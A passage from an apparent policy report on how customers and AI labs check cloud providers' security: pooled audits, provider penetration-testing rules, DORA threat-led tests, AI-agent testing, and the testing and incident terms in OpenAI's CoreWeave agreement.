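The group audits the provider's side of the shared responsibility model, from the data center and hardware up to the hypervisor, along with the provider's platform, access management and staff. Each member still has to audit how it has set up its own accounts and software.

In the process Girg and Bahnemann describe, the group and the provider first agree on a rough scope and a period for the audit. The members then decide among themselves which risks are most severe and write a detailed plan before sending the provider a letter with the scope, the dates, the auditors' names and a first request for documents. The provider may have more influence in practice. DiMaria, Bako and Pfeiffer's webinar *Pooled audits*, with CCAG participants from Commerzbank, describes the scope and method as agreed with the provider.

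CCAG bases its questions on the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The 2021 version has 197 control objectives in 17 domains. Each objective describes a result, such as promptly removing the access of staff who leave, and the auditors have to work out how to test it. Using a ready-made list means that forty firms don't have to reconcile forty questionnaires. The provider can also reuse some of the evidence it collected for its certificates.

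The auditors choose parts of the matrix for each audit. In 2023 they covered areas including access management, logging, and encryption and key management, according to AWS. They also chose particular services, such as virtual machine rental, and locations, such as AWS's Frankfurt region. Tuffers says the members divide the control domains among themselves, so a good encryption specialist at one bank can examine encryption for everybody.

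### Remote and on-site work

Before the 2023 fieldwork, AWS gave the auditors online courses and held briefings in Paris, Barcelona and London. This preparation is useful because auditors who have to ask what each service does will waste much of their time with the provider's engineers. But it also means the auditors learn the system from the company they are about to audit, and they may pick up its assumptions about which parts are safe.

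The auditors then examined samples of evidence through a secure online portal and interviewed AWS specialists by video. They also worked on site at Amazon's second headquarters, in Arlington, Virginia.

CCAG's 2020 audit of Google Cloud took place entirely online because of the pandemic. The group then had 39 members, and the audit lasted about six months (Urbas, 2021, *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*). The auditors read the evidence in Google Drive and interviewed staff over Google Meet. Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, said Google had given the auditors extensive insight into its processes and live systems. She said that by checking documents, reviewing samples and interviewing specialists, they had been able to "reasonably satisfy" the members' own risk assessments.

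Hepp's cautious wording seems about right for a remote audit. An auditor on a video call can ask an engineer to look up the former technician's badge in the live system, which is much better evidence than a policy document. But the auditor sees only what the engineer puts on the screen and can't try the badge at the door.

On-site audit work doesn't necessarily include a visit to a data hall. The 2018 plan provided for inspections of data and operation centres, but the Arlington site is an office. For the 2024 audit, the auditors did all their fieldwork on site at one location in Europe and one in North America, but AWS does not say whether either was a data centre. A customer worried about someone opening the servers would want the auditors to see the data halls.

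All the firms in a CCAG audit can see the full plans, evidence and reports, so each can reach its own opinion. Keeping the evidence in the provider's portal limits the number of copies that could leak. But the firms may need the evidence again when they check the fixes, so they should agree beforehand on what they may copy.

### The report and the repairs

After the fieldwork, the auditors write down their observations, and the provider checks the facts before receiving the final report. Each member, rather than the auditors, decides how much an observation matters to its own business. For example, if a provider is slow to remove access for departing staff at one site, a bank that runs its payments there may consider this urgent, while a bank that uses another region may not.

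AWS says that only the participants in a pooled audit and their regulators can see the results. A bank that uses the same service but did not take part cannot see them, although it could get a SOC 2 report on that service.

Getting the faults fixed is a separate job from the audit. Tuffers complained good-humouredly that his team inherits all the findings and has to "chase the cloud service providers to get that fixed". Girg and Bahnemann allow for follow-up by either one firm or the group. Group follow-up is better because a provider can put off one medium-sized customer much more easily than forty that ask for the same repair by the same date.

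### Audits since 2017

According to Tuffers, CCAG has more than 40 members and audits all three hyperscalers every year. The AWS audits are the best documented publicly, since AWS regularly announces them.

| Audit | Provider | Size of group | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAG pilot, 2017 | AWS | Not stated | Second half of 2017 |
| CCAG, 2018 | Microsoft Azure | Not stated | Planned for April to July |
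| CCAG, 2020 | Google Cloud | 39 members | Remote |
| CCAG, 2022 | AWS | More than 50 members | Remote, and on site in Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt |
| CCAG, 2023 | AWS | More than 50 members | Remote, and on site in Arlington |
| CCAG, 2024 | AWS | Not stated | On site at two locations |
| German insurers, announced August 2024 | AWS | 35 participants | Remote |
| German insurers, announced March 2026 | AWS | 36 participants | Remote |

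Much less is public about the Microsoft audits. *Pooled audits on cloud service providers* (2020), a notice from IIA Netherlands, the Dutch institute of internal auditors, introduces a two-part article by participants about pooled audits at two providers in 2018 and 2019. The providers were probably Microsoft and AWS, since the plan was to audit Azure in 2018, and AWS counts its 2023 audit as the fifth annual one, which would put the first in 2019.

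The audits of AWS in 2022 and 2024 each ran from February to December. The 2024 audit included incident response, privileged users, suppliers, and how AWS manages staff from hiring to departure, which is where an auditor would check whether people who leave lose their access. In July 2025, AWS announced that the 2024 audit was complete and that it had already begun the 2025 audit.

### Pools with a hired auditor

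Customers can also pool their money and hire one auditor. German insurers have done this twice at AWS through their trade association, GDV, using the security company DCSO. AWS says the 35 firms in the first audit accounted for more than 70% of the German market by revenue, because large insurance groups could share the report among their companies. The auditors used C5, a set of cloud security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and worked by video and through a secure portal.

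The insurers chose the auditor for the first audit, but AWS and the auditor agreed on the assessment criteria, so AWS helped to decide what would count as good security. This is close to what CISPE had asked for in 2017.

The insurers found the second audit efficient, though AWS reports that planning and coordination took substantial effort. Two insurance company representatives attended the interviews for the first time, which gave them a better idea of the audit's quality. Other pools should also send representatives to interviews, because an insurer that only reads the final report can't tell whether the auditor pressed an evasive engineer or moved on to the next question.

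London has its own pool, the Cloud Pooled Audit Group. The accounting firm Grant Thornton developed it from 2019 with a member of the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists (WCIT), a City of London trade guild. In January 2025, WCIT (2025) announced that the group had completed its first audit of a major cloud provider, which it did not name, on behalf of British and global banks, and that more banks had joined for the next series. The Chartered IIA's *Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum* (2024), notes from a meeting of British internal auditors, records Grant Thornton's account of a pilot with Google that brought "significant savings" compared with separate audits. The claim is plausible, though Grant Thornton was promoting the service.

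CCAG's approach takes more of its members' time, but their auditors learn how the provider works and can use that knowledge the following year. A hired firm suits a customer that has no auditor to spare. The customer still gets a report written by someone else, as it would with SOC 2, but the auditor works for the customers instead of the provider.

The European Banking Federation's *Cloud auditing* (2022) covers both the assurance material that providers supply and pooled audits. It deals only with institutions that buy directly from a cloud provider. CCAG's entry conditions have a similar limit, so a bank whose payroll supplier runs on AWS can't join an audit of AWS on the basis of its contract with the supplier.

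Pooled audits also exist outside finance. Chambers reports in *Independent audit confirms Azure ready for regulated life sciences workloads* that a Joint Audit Group for the life sciences industry has audited Azure against the quality rules that apply to companies in that industry. DORA does not cover these companies, so customers can pool audits without a financial regulator's backing, though life sciences companies also have strict rules to satisfy.

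### What each member saves

Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the savings with two customers whose separate audits would each take 100 units of work. Most of the questions are the same, so 80 units are common to both audits and 20 are specific to each customer. The provider handles 200 units if the customers audit separately and 120 if they audit together.

The same split gives a rough idea of the cost for a larger group. Suppose a thorough audit takes one bank 400 auditor days at €1,000 a day. In a pool, the members share the 320 days of common work equally, and each spends 80 days on its own questions. Each also needs 12 days for legal agreements, meetings and reading the others' work. All these numbers are invented.

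| Members | Share of common work | Own questions | Coordination | Days per member | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (alone) | 320 | 80 | 0 | 400 | €400,000 |
| 5 | 64 | 80 | 12 | 156 | €156,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 80 | 12 | 124 | €124,000 |
| 40 | 8 | 80 | 12 | 100 | €100,000 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first few members. Going from one bank to five saves each bank 244 days, while going from ten to forty saves each only another 24. The actual saving from the last thirty would be even smaller, because coordinating a bigger group takes longer.

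A large pool is more useful for making the audit deeper. If forty members doubled the common work to 640 days, each would contribute 16 days instead of eight, and its total would rise from 100 days to 108. A bank with only 100 auditor days could do a quarter of the original audit alone, but with eight more days it could take part in a pooled audit twice as thorough.

The provider saves even more. Its staff would have to deal with 16,000 auditor days for forty separate audits, against 3,520 for the pool. But 3,200 of the pool's days go to members' individual questions. A provider that wanted to save more time would therefore try to cut these questions, and a customer with an unusual worry should resist, because no other member will ask about it.

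### Skill and bargaining power

Pooling gives customers a more skilled audit team. A single bank may have only one auditor who understands cloud systems, and a provider's engineers can easily overwhelm them. A pool can send specialists in several fields, who can remember the following year what the provider promised to fix.

A pool's bargaining power is limited. CCAG admits only firms that already have the right to audit, so it can't create that right for a customer whose contract lacks it. It mostly helps its members get better answers sooner. Even this took effort in 2022, when, according to AWS, members thanked its audit team for promoting their audit rights within the company and for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information". Some other parts of AWS were evidently slow to respond to more than 50 financial institutions, five years after the pilot, and a single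 bank would probably have waited longer.

### Compromise and secrecy

Members have to agree on which risks are the most severe, so the common scope favours risks that most of them share. Every bank cares about who can log in to the provider's systems, for example, but a bank that suspects a particular maintenance contractor at one site may find that the others would rather spend the time on encryption. It could still pursue this as one of its own questions or in a separate audit, but it would lose most of the savings from pooling.

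Pooled audits are also slow. The 2018 plan allowed about seven months from the call for participants to the report, and two of the AWS audits took about eleven months. The lab with the unexplained restarts needed its host's login records within days, so a pool can't replace an individual right to audit after a suspected intrusion. A pool could help its members prepare for such an audit by finding out in advance which logs the provider keeps and for how long.

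Because the results are secret, it is hard for anyone outside a pool to judge how well the method works. For example, Microsoft's 2016 signing key stayed active for two years too long. If CCAG audited Microsoft every year, as Tuffers describes, its auditors were there at least once during that time. They may not have asked about consumer keys, or they may have received a wrong answer, or reported the problem and waited for Microsoft to fix it. An outsider can't tell which of these happened, and each would lead to a quite different conclusion about pooled audits.

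Most public accounts of the AWS and Google audits come from the companies themselves, which quote the auditors' thanks. AWS's announcements of the CCAG audits include plenty of praise but don't say how many faults the auditors found or how many AWS has fixed. The auditors' own supervisors expect them to take the work seriously, and Tuffers confirms that they do find problems, so the lack of figures doesn't mean they were lenient.

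Some secrecy is necessary while a fault remains unfixed, but a pool could publish how many serious faults it found, and how many were still unfixed a year later, without helping attackers. Members could ask the provider to agree to this when they negotiate the confidentiality waivers, before it knows whether the numbers will be embarrassing.

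## Penetration tests run by cloud customers

In a pooled audit, the auditors mostly ask a provider's engineers to show that its defences work. A penetration tester tries to get past those defences and may find a fault the engineers didn't know about. Most cloud customers can hire a tester without asking their provider first, as long as the tester attacks only what the customer has built. Few customers are allowed to test the provider's own systems, such as the badge system, the management network and the software that keeps customers apart.

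### What customers may attack

In June 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring approval for penetration tests of Azure resources. Customers may scan and attack the virtual machines and applications they own, or authorise an outside firm in writing to do so. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers needn't contact Google before a test, provided it affects only their own projects.

AWS also lets customers test resources in their own accounts without approval, but only for services on a list. In 2022, the list in AWS's *Penetration Testing* policy had eight entries, including rented servers and databases. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, gives a list of 14.

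AWS does not let customers run penetration tests on Amazon Connect, its service for running call centers. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* cites the risk of damage and tells customers with security requirements to ask their account team. A bank that answers its customers' calls through Connect therefore has to rely on AWS's own tests. Permission can also depend on the country. Azure's Chinese service requires approval and seven days' notice for tests that Microsoft allows elsewhere without either.

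Neoclouds can be stricter. Nebius lets customers test the software they run on its platform, but they must scan gently and may not try to escape from a virtual machine. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans testing any CoreWeave system or network, or doing security research "on or using" its services, without prior written consent. Read literally, a lab would need consent even to measure how well its new model can hack a practice network on rented servers. Large customers can negotiate different terms, and OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave has its own testing clause.

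AWS, Microsoft, Nebius and CoreWeave all ban flooding, which means sending a system so much traffic that it slows down or stops. Customers share network equipment, so a flood aimed at one can also affect others. To test whether its website would survive a flood, a customer can hire a company that AWS or Microsoft has approved to simulate one. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* caps the traffic at 20 gigabits per second and lets AWS stop the simulation at any time. The customer must already subscribe to AWS's paid protection service, and the results are AWS's confidential information. Real attackers can send far more traffic, so passing the test shows only that the site can withstand a fairly small attack.

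| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | Nebius | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own systems | No approval for listed services | No approval | No approval | Allowed under its rules | Written consent, on a literal reading |
| Closed to testers | AWS's infrastructure and services | Other customers' systems and data | Other customers' applications | Shared platform, other customers | CoreWeave's systems, without consent |
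| Simulated flooding | Approved companies, with limits | Approved companies | No separate rule in its FAQ | Banned | Banned |
| Reporting a flaw in the provider's systems | Immediately | Immediately | Through its reward programme | Within 24 hours | Promptly |

A customer whose tester causes damage usually has to pay for it. Nebius holds customers liable for damage from breaking its testing rules, and Oracle holds them liable for any damage their testers cause to Oracle or to other customers. An earlier version of Microsoft's rules, the *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, made customers liable for damage from breaking them. In the current rules, Microsoft instead warns of suspension and legal action, and the customer's existing contract remains in force.

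Nebius has the shortest deadline for reporting accidental access to another customer's data. The tester must stop and tell Nebius within one hour. This is demanding but fair, because the other customer may need to act at once.

Oracle has the most elaborate rules. A customer must give five business days' notice even to test its own resources. By default it may test each service only once a year, for at most ten days, and any outside tester must come from Oracle's list. With approval and a signed addendum, a customer may test some of Oracle's own services, but not the control plane, the software through which Oracle manages them. All findings are confidential, so a customer that discovers a serious flaw can't warn another customer with the same problem.

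### Where the permission stops

For example, a lab might run a model on an AWS virtual machine and hire a tester to try to steal the weights. The tester scans the machine from the internet, finds a bug in the software that serves the model, and uses it to gain administrator access to the machine. A password stored there opens the lab's storage account, which holds another copy of the weights. AWS's rules allow all of this because the software, the password and the storage belong to the lab.

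A thief might next try to break out of the virtual machine into the hypervisor beneath it. The tester can't try this, or attack the management network or the servers' firmware, because AWS doesn't let customers test infrastructure outside their own accounts. The lab can fix its software and change the password, but it still doesn't know whether another customer could reach the weights through that infrastructure.

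Microsoft lets customers go slightly further. It encourages them to set up trial accounts and test whether one can access another, and to try breaking out of certain shared services. A tester who succeeds must stop immediately and report it. Microsoft forbids testers to explore its internal network, run more code or move to another machine. A successful test can therefore prove that there is a flaw in the separation between customers, but not how much an intruder could reach by exploiting it.

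Microsoft also forbids testers to use anyone else's login, even one that has leaked publicly. If the lab with the restarting servers had rented them from Microsoft, its tester could not have tried the former technician's account. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* excludes physical attacks on data centers and any attempt to deceive staff from its disclosure programme for outside researchers, so a tester could not try the technician's old badge under that programme. Such tests are among the most useful for a lab worried about people with access to the hardware, and the lab can get them only through a contract.

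On a neocloud, a customer can sometimes easily reach the boundary of what it may test. After testing 32 clusters, Nanos and colleagues recommended that neoclouds stop giving tenants access to the baseboard management controllers and stop relying on containers alone to separate tenants, according to Hedgehog, a networking company. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the machine's operating system with other containers. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) reports that one neocloud had used isolation software against its maker's advice. On a neocloud with such weaknesses, a customer might discover that it can reach a management controller from inside its own server. Under rules like those of Nebius, which put shared components off limits, the customer would have to report this without checking whether it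 could log in.

Providers have a good reason to bar testers from attacking the hypervisor on shared machines, because a failed attack could crash the server and interrupt several customers' work. That reason mostly doesn't apply to a dedicated cluster, where a crash would hurt only the customer that ordered the test. The provider's administrators may still manage the cluster over a network they also use for other sites, so the provider could reasonably ask testers to stay off that network.

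### The provider's own tests and bug bounties

Providers also test the layers that customers can't. Nebius AI said in 2024 that it regularly hired outside experts, and Oracle gives test summaries for several services to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Before relying on a summary, a customer should ask what the testers were allowed to attack, because a clean summary may come from a test that covered the provider's public website but not its management network.

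A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. Microsoft offers up to $250,000. Google also has a reward programme, while AWS takes reports through the platform HackerOne and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Researchers must report a suspected flaw to AWS within 72 hours and may not enter another customer's environment without permission. AWS's rules for customers forbid a company from assessing AWS's services, but its rules for researchers can give the same company legal protection for doing so. AWS urges researchers to discuss their methods with its security staff first, which would be wise for any customer that wants to rely on this protection.

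CoreWeave similarly waives the restrictions in its use policy, on a limited basis, for researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It promises not to take legal action against them over accidental violations, and asks for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

Bug bounties work best for services that anyone can rent cheaply, so a lab with an unusual cluster can expect less help from outside researchers than a company with an ordinary website. A student can open two trial accounts on Azure and look for a way from one into the other, but can't rent a dedicated cluster with thousands of accelerators or get access to one that a lab already occupies. Researchers also choose what to examine, so an absence of reports may mean only that nobody looked.

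### Findings that crossed between customers

Outside researchers have found flaws that customers' ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, discovered one in Entra ID, the service that controls logins for Microsoft's business customers. Mollema explained in *One Token to rule them all* (2025) that the flaw could have let someone from one organisation act as any user, including an administrator, in almost any other. Mollema confirmed it with test accounts and reported it on 14 July. Microsoft deployed a fix within three days and found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw.

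The speed was impressive, but the flaw resembled the one that let intruders into government mailboxes in 2023. In both cases, Microsoft's software accepted a login token that it should have rejected. An intruder could also have read information about a customer's users and settings without leaving a record in the customer's logs, so the customer would have had little chance of noticing.

In the second case, researchers at a company called Accomplish found a flaw in the container service of Cloudflare, which runs programs for customers on shared servers. The flaw let a customer read data that other customers' deleted containers had left on the disk, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) had fixed the flaw by the time it published its account in September. A lab can protect its weights from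 this kind of flaw by encrypting them on the disk and keeping the key elsewhere, since whoever rents the machine next would find only scrambled data.

In the third case, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many cloud servers, let a guest virtual machine read its host's memory, so encrypting the disk would not have helped. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported in October that this worked in the live service of Vercel, a cloud company whose sandboxes run untrusted code, including code written by AI. Researchers also ran their own code on a host, but only in a laboratory. Memory often holds passwords and keys in readable form, so an intruder may not need to control a host to do serious damage.

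A customer could have come across the Cloudflare flaw while examining its own container's disk, so even a modest test can expose a fault in the provider's layer. The Entra flaw was much harder to find because it depended on how Microsoft's internal services trusted one another. An auditor reading documents would probably have missed it too.

### Threat-led tests under DORA

European law requires some financial firms to carry out more ambitious tests. The 2019 EBA guidelines called only for banks to be able to test where relevant. Under Article 26 of DORA, firms that the authorities select must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, on the live systems that support them. The testers first learn which attackers are likely to target the firm and then imitate them.

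The technical standards in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190 select firms mainly by size and importance. The selected firms include the banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, the institutions that clear and settle securities trades, and the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers. Authorities can excuse one of these firms or add another after considering its risks and the maturity of its technology. Very small firms are exempt.

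A small control team within the firm organises the test with the authority and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems. Under the standards, the testers must spend at least 12 weeks on the attack itself. If they get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, so that one strong defence doesn't stop them from finding weaknesses behind it. Testers and defenders then go through the attacks together, and the firm sends the authority a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

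Article 27 requires testers to have proven expertise and insurance against their own misconduct and negligence, and to hold a certificate or follow a formal code of conduct. Firms can use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire outside testers for every third test. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must always hire outside testers.

The firm has to consider outsourced systems when it decides what to test, and the authority checks the scope. If the scope includes a cloud provider, the firm must ensure that the provider takes part, and the firm remains responsible for the test. Article 30 also requires contracts for critical or important functions to oblige the provider to cooperate. The provider therefore can't just refer the firm to its public testing policy, but it can still negotiate which machines the testers may attack and when they must stop.

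Separate tests could burden a provider. If 30 banks each had to test the same provider every three years, it would face an average of ten tests a year. At 12 weeks each, those tests would take 120 weeks in total, so on average more than two teams would be attacking its systems at once. The provider's defenders might struggle to tell these teams from each other, let alone from a real intruder.

Under Article 26(4) of DORA, one pooled test can serve several financial firms only if the provider's participation in an ordinary test is likely to harm its service to customers not covered by DORA, or the confidentiality of their data. A firm and the provider can then agree in writing that the provider will hire an outside tester to run the test under the direction of one designated financial firm. The test must cover the relevant services that support the participants' critical or important functions,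 and it counts as a threat-led test for each of them. The number of participants must suit the complexity of the services. The technical standards also provide for joint tests by firms in the same group that share systems or an internal technology supplier.

Having the provider hire the tester is a weakness because the tester may want more work from the provider. The designated firm directs the test and the authority is involved, which should limit this problem. The banks also get a realistic attack on the provider's live systems, which almost no customer gets under a public testing policy.

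A frontier lab can't order such a test under DORA. But if it trains a model in the same cloud, it is one of the outside customers the pooled test is meant to protect. A lab whose model supports a bank's critical function could also fall within the scope of the bank's test.

### Cheap attacks by AI agents

Limits such as Oracle's one test a year made more sense when a test took several skilled people weeks. AI agents can now do some of this work. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had agents try to break into simulated company networks. An attempt like this could cost far less in model fees than a human team would charge.

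Evidence is mixed on how much AI has already increased the number of known flaws. Nanos and colleagues compared organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to have AI find flaws in important software, with a control group. Flaw reports rose significantly more among members after the project began, though members may have had more reason to report what they found. For the Linux kernel, the effect was not statistically significant.

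Providers have begun to sell such agents themselves. In March, AWS (2026) released one that tests customers' systems on its own cloud and on others, including Azure and Google Cloud. Most tests finish within 16 hours, according to AWS. Customers must prove that they control a web address before the agent will attack it, and the network blocks requests to addresses outside the agreed scope. These controls let the provider enforce the limits of a test technically instead of relying on testers to follow the policy. The agent looks mainly for faults in web applications, and AWS doesn't present it as a replacement for professional testers.

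AI agents that can test systems cheaply strengthen the case for allowing more tests. Attackers don't ask for permission, so a rule against customers testing the hypervisor stops only the people who would have reported a flaw. If an agent can find a flaw for a few hundred dollars, a year between tests gives attackers plenty of time to find it first.

But AI agents also make it riskier to let every customer test live shared systems. A human tester who breaks out of a virtual machine can stop and call the provider. An agent may take several more steps before anyone reads its log, and thousands of customers could run one on the same day. Real attackers could hide among the testers or claim to be testing. Providers would be right to keep the ban on attacking live shared infrastructure, but they should relax limits on how often customers test their own systems.

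Providers could instead let testers attack a small replica of their cloud, with the same hypervisor, firmware and management network but invented customers, much as AISI built imitation company networks for its models to attack. Testers could then continue past the first break-in to find out how far an intruder would get. At the assumed $200 a run, attacking the replica every day for a year would cost $73,000 in model fees. That is trivial for a hyperscaler, although building and updating the replica would cost much more. Providers could report how many routes between customers the agents found and how long each repair took, without describing the routes.

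Testing a replica wouldn't reveal a mistake on one particular cluster, such as a controller that technicians left open during installation. For a dedicated cluster, the provider could let the customer's agents attack the real servers, including their firmware and management controllers, after installation but before the customer loads any weights. At that point there is nothing to steal and no training run to interrupt. The provider would have to disconnect the cluster from the network it uses to manage other sites, and reinstall the firmware afterwards in case an agent had altered it. The customer would also need to repeat the test after major changes, because a technician who replaces a faulty server could leave the new server's controller open.

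## What published compute contracts give AI developers

An AI developer needs a contract that lets it run penetration tests on its compute provider's servers before loading any weights, or question the provider's night staff after a suspicious restart. Developers rarely disclose these contracts. A few are public because US rules require listed companies to file certain contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them.

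Companies don't have to file most ordinary business contracts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains one exception, which is a contract on which the company's business is "substantially dependent". A neocloud with a few enormous customers is more likely to have such a contract than Amazon or Microsoft, so outsiders can learn more about neoclouds than about hyperscalers from the public record.

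The most useful published contracts are CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta, which CoreWeave has filed. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, an index of the company's filed contracts, lists a handful of customer agreements alongside loan guarantees and job offers. The filed copies are incomplete because a company may redact terms that it considers immaterial and treats as private. CoreWeave also needed OpenAI's consent before filing, so OpenAI probably had some say in which terms to redact.

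### OpenAI's bare-metal agreement

OpenAI and CoreWeave signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* for bare-metal servers on 7 and 8 May 2025. CoreWeave supplies the machines and the technicians who repair them, and OpenAI secures whatever it runs on them. The agreement may not cover every machine OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, because a CoreWeave loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha refers to another OpenAI agreement, dated 7 March 2025 and since amended.

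The bare-metal agreement clearly protects model weights, because its data protections apply to any file that OpenAI stores or creates in its part of the service, not just the personal data covered by standard privacy terms. CoreWeave may look at these files only when required by law or a government demand, and must tell OpenAI in writing first. These terms are stricter than CoreWeave's public statement that it accesses customer data as needed for critical operations.

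### A right to attack CoreWeave's systems

CoreWeave's public rules ban customers from testing its systems without written consent. Section 4(b) of its agreement with OpenAI takes almost the opposite approach, setting out what OpenAI must do if it tries to "probe, scan, penetrate, or test the vulnerability of a CoreWeave System", get past CoreWeave's login checks, or research malware on its machines. The section doesn't explicitly say that OpenAI may do these things, but it later refers to "the foregoing right to conduct Customer Security Testing", so CoreWeave would struggle to argue that OpenAI has no such right.

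The right is broad. "CoreWeave Systems" include all the equipment that CoreWeave, its subcontractors and its suppliers use to provide the service. The definition covers the management network and the baseboard management controllers, and arguably a landlord's badge system. The filed text doesn't require OpenAI to give notice, wait for approval or choose a tester from a list, and it sets no limit on the number of tests. OpenAI's testers should still ask the landlord before attacking the badge system, because CoreWeave can't give permission to break into someone else's computer.

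In return, OpenAI must promptly give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information. If the results concern something CoreWeave built to OpenAI's specifications, they are confidential to both companies. OpenAI can use the findings to enforce its rights under the agreement, for example by demanding that CoreWeave meet its security standards. It can't warn other labs that rent from CoreWeave, so other customers may never benefit from the findings. It can tell a government agency only if the law requires it or CoreWeave agrees.

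An outage caused by a test doesn't count against CoreWeave's uptime targets. OpenAI must also take reasonable precautions against causing a security incident, and is liable if it doesn't, up to an amount the companies redacted. Both terms seem fair, since CoreWeave doesn't control when or how OpenAI runs its tests.

Section 3(c) of the agreement could also narrow the right to test. It bars each company from reverse engineering the other's systems, except for agreed development work. But a tester may need to take apart and study a controller's firmware to find out whether someone has altered it. The filed text does not exempt security testing from the ban, so CoreWeave could allow a test attack but object to the analysis afterwards.

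The acceptable use policy attached to the agreement as Exhibit B may also limit the testing right. CoreWeave did not file that exhibit, but if it repeats the public policy's ban on testing, it would conflict with section 4(b), and under section 13(e) the exhibits prevail over the body of the contract. OpenAI could argue that nobody would write detailed rules for a right that didn't exist. If it lost that argument, CoreWeave still couldn't end the agreement over a breach of the policy, but OpenAI would have to cover third-party claims against CoreWeave arising from the breach, with no upper limit. A lab copying this clause should add a sentence saying that the testing right prevails over the policy.

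### Paying for stricter security

Section 4(g) requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's data at least as well as it protects its own and other customers' data. CoreWeave must also meet the standards in Exhibit E and keep up with recognised industry standards such as SOC 2, so OpenAI benefits if the rest of the industry improves. The comparison with other customers is also valuable, but it would be hard to enforce because OpenAI can't see how CoreWeave protects their data.

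If OpenAI wants anything stricter, it must request a new feature under section 2(b). Suppose CoreWeave cancels departing technicians' badges within a day, and OpenAI wants this done within an hour. CoreWeave must agree unless the change is technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus CoreWeave's usual margin. If CoreWeave says the change is impracticable and OpenAI disagrees, the two companies must meet within ten days to look for an alternative.

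This is a good arrangement for a rich customer. Providers often object that special requests disrupt a uniform service, but CoreWeave has agreed to consider them at a price that covers its costs. However, both companies still have to sign a new order form, so CoreWeave could accept a request in principle and then spend months negotiating the details, though the pricing formula leaves less to argue about.

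### What OpenAI can ask to see

CoreWeave must provide information about its security standards "upon reasonable prior request". This entitles OpenAI to learn that CoreWeave has a rule about departing technicians, but not necessarily to see the badge log that would show whether CoreWeave follows it. OpenAI can't rely much on a security questionnaire either, because under section 13(e) of CoreWeave's agreement, neither company is bound by CoreWeave's answers to a questionnaire or by terms in OpenAI's onboarding process.

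OpenAI gets much more after a security incident. CoreWeave must notify it without undue delay, by a deadline that the companies redacted, and then "cooperate fully" in the investigation. CoreWeave must also preserve all related records and other evidence, and consult OpenAI on a plan to prevent a recurrence. A similar duty to preserve evidence could have saved the camera footage that the lab with the restarting servers lost under its weak clause.

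The definition of an incident covers any case in which an unauthorised person gets OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI caused this by breaking the agreement. It also covers unauthorised entry to a subcontractor's facility associated with that information, such as a landlord's machine hall, even if the intruder takes nothing. The definition has no matching rule for buildings that CoreWeave runs itself. If someone entered one of those without authorisation, OpenAI would have to show that the intruder reached its information, which may be what it wants to investigate.

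OpenAI can also learn from routine maintenance notices and repair tickets. CoreWeave must announce planned maintenance at least five business days ahead, or 24 hours ahead if it is critical. The companies also agreed to set up a ticketing process for repairs in the data center. If the tickets record which technician opened which server, OpenAI could compare them with its own logs and spot a server that went offline without a matching repair. This could expose an unexplained visit sooner than a yearly inspection would, although it is not an audit.

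### Exhibit E

The filed body of the agreement has no separate audit clause and gives OpenAI no express right to enter a data center. OpenAI may still have audit or entry rights, because the detailed security terms are in Exhibit E, and CoreWeave filed only that exhibit's title. A right to inspect would naturally go in Exhibit E, and would prevail over any conflicting term in the body.

The rest of the agreement contains a few clues about the security standards, which describe CoreWeave's security programme and minimum standards and include a policy of keeping none of OpenAI's data. The standards also let OpenAI ask CoreWeave to suspend the service, which suggests the lawyers planned for emergencies in which OpenAI would want its machines cut off quickly. The definition of confidential information includes material obtained "through inspection or observation". This might refer to site visits,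 but it is weak evidence because the phrase is common legal wording.

If CoreWeave handles personal data for OpenAI under the GDPR, the data processing agreement (Exhibit C-1) should also contain an audit right, though that right may not cover the model weights. CoreWeave did not file that exhibit either.

### CoreWeave's subcontractors

Under section 13(h), CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval, which can be an email, before it gives a subcontractor any work materially related to the service. It can use its own affiliates without asking. The companies blacked out the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI had already approved. CoreWeave promises that its subcontractors will meet the security standards, and it is liable for their mistakes as if it had made them itself.

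These terms let OpenAI reject a subcontractor it distrusts but give it no way to check one it has accepted. A data center landlord may not count as a subcontractor, since it could argue that it supplies a building and power but performs none of CoreWeave's service.

### The restarting servers under OpenAI's terms

In the earlier example, three bare-metal servers restarted at 2 a.m. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, the lab would know immediately that CoreWeave had not announced any maintenance. This would rule out planned work, but a hardware fault could still explain the restarts.

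The lab could then report a suspected incident and ask CoreWeave to preserve the logs. CoreWeave might reply that three restarts don't prove that anyone saw confidential information, so the duty to cooperate hasn't begun. It could also say that logging in remotely with a former technician's login, as the intruder did, is different from entering a subcontractor's facility. CoreWeave must monitor its systems for suspicious activity, but the filed text doesn't require it to report that activity unless it is a security incident.

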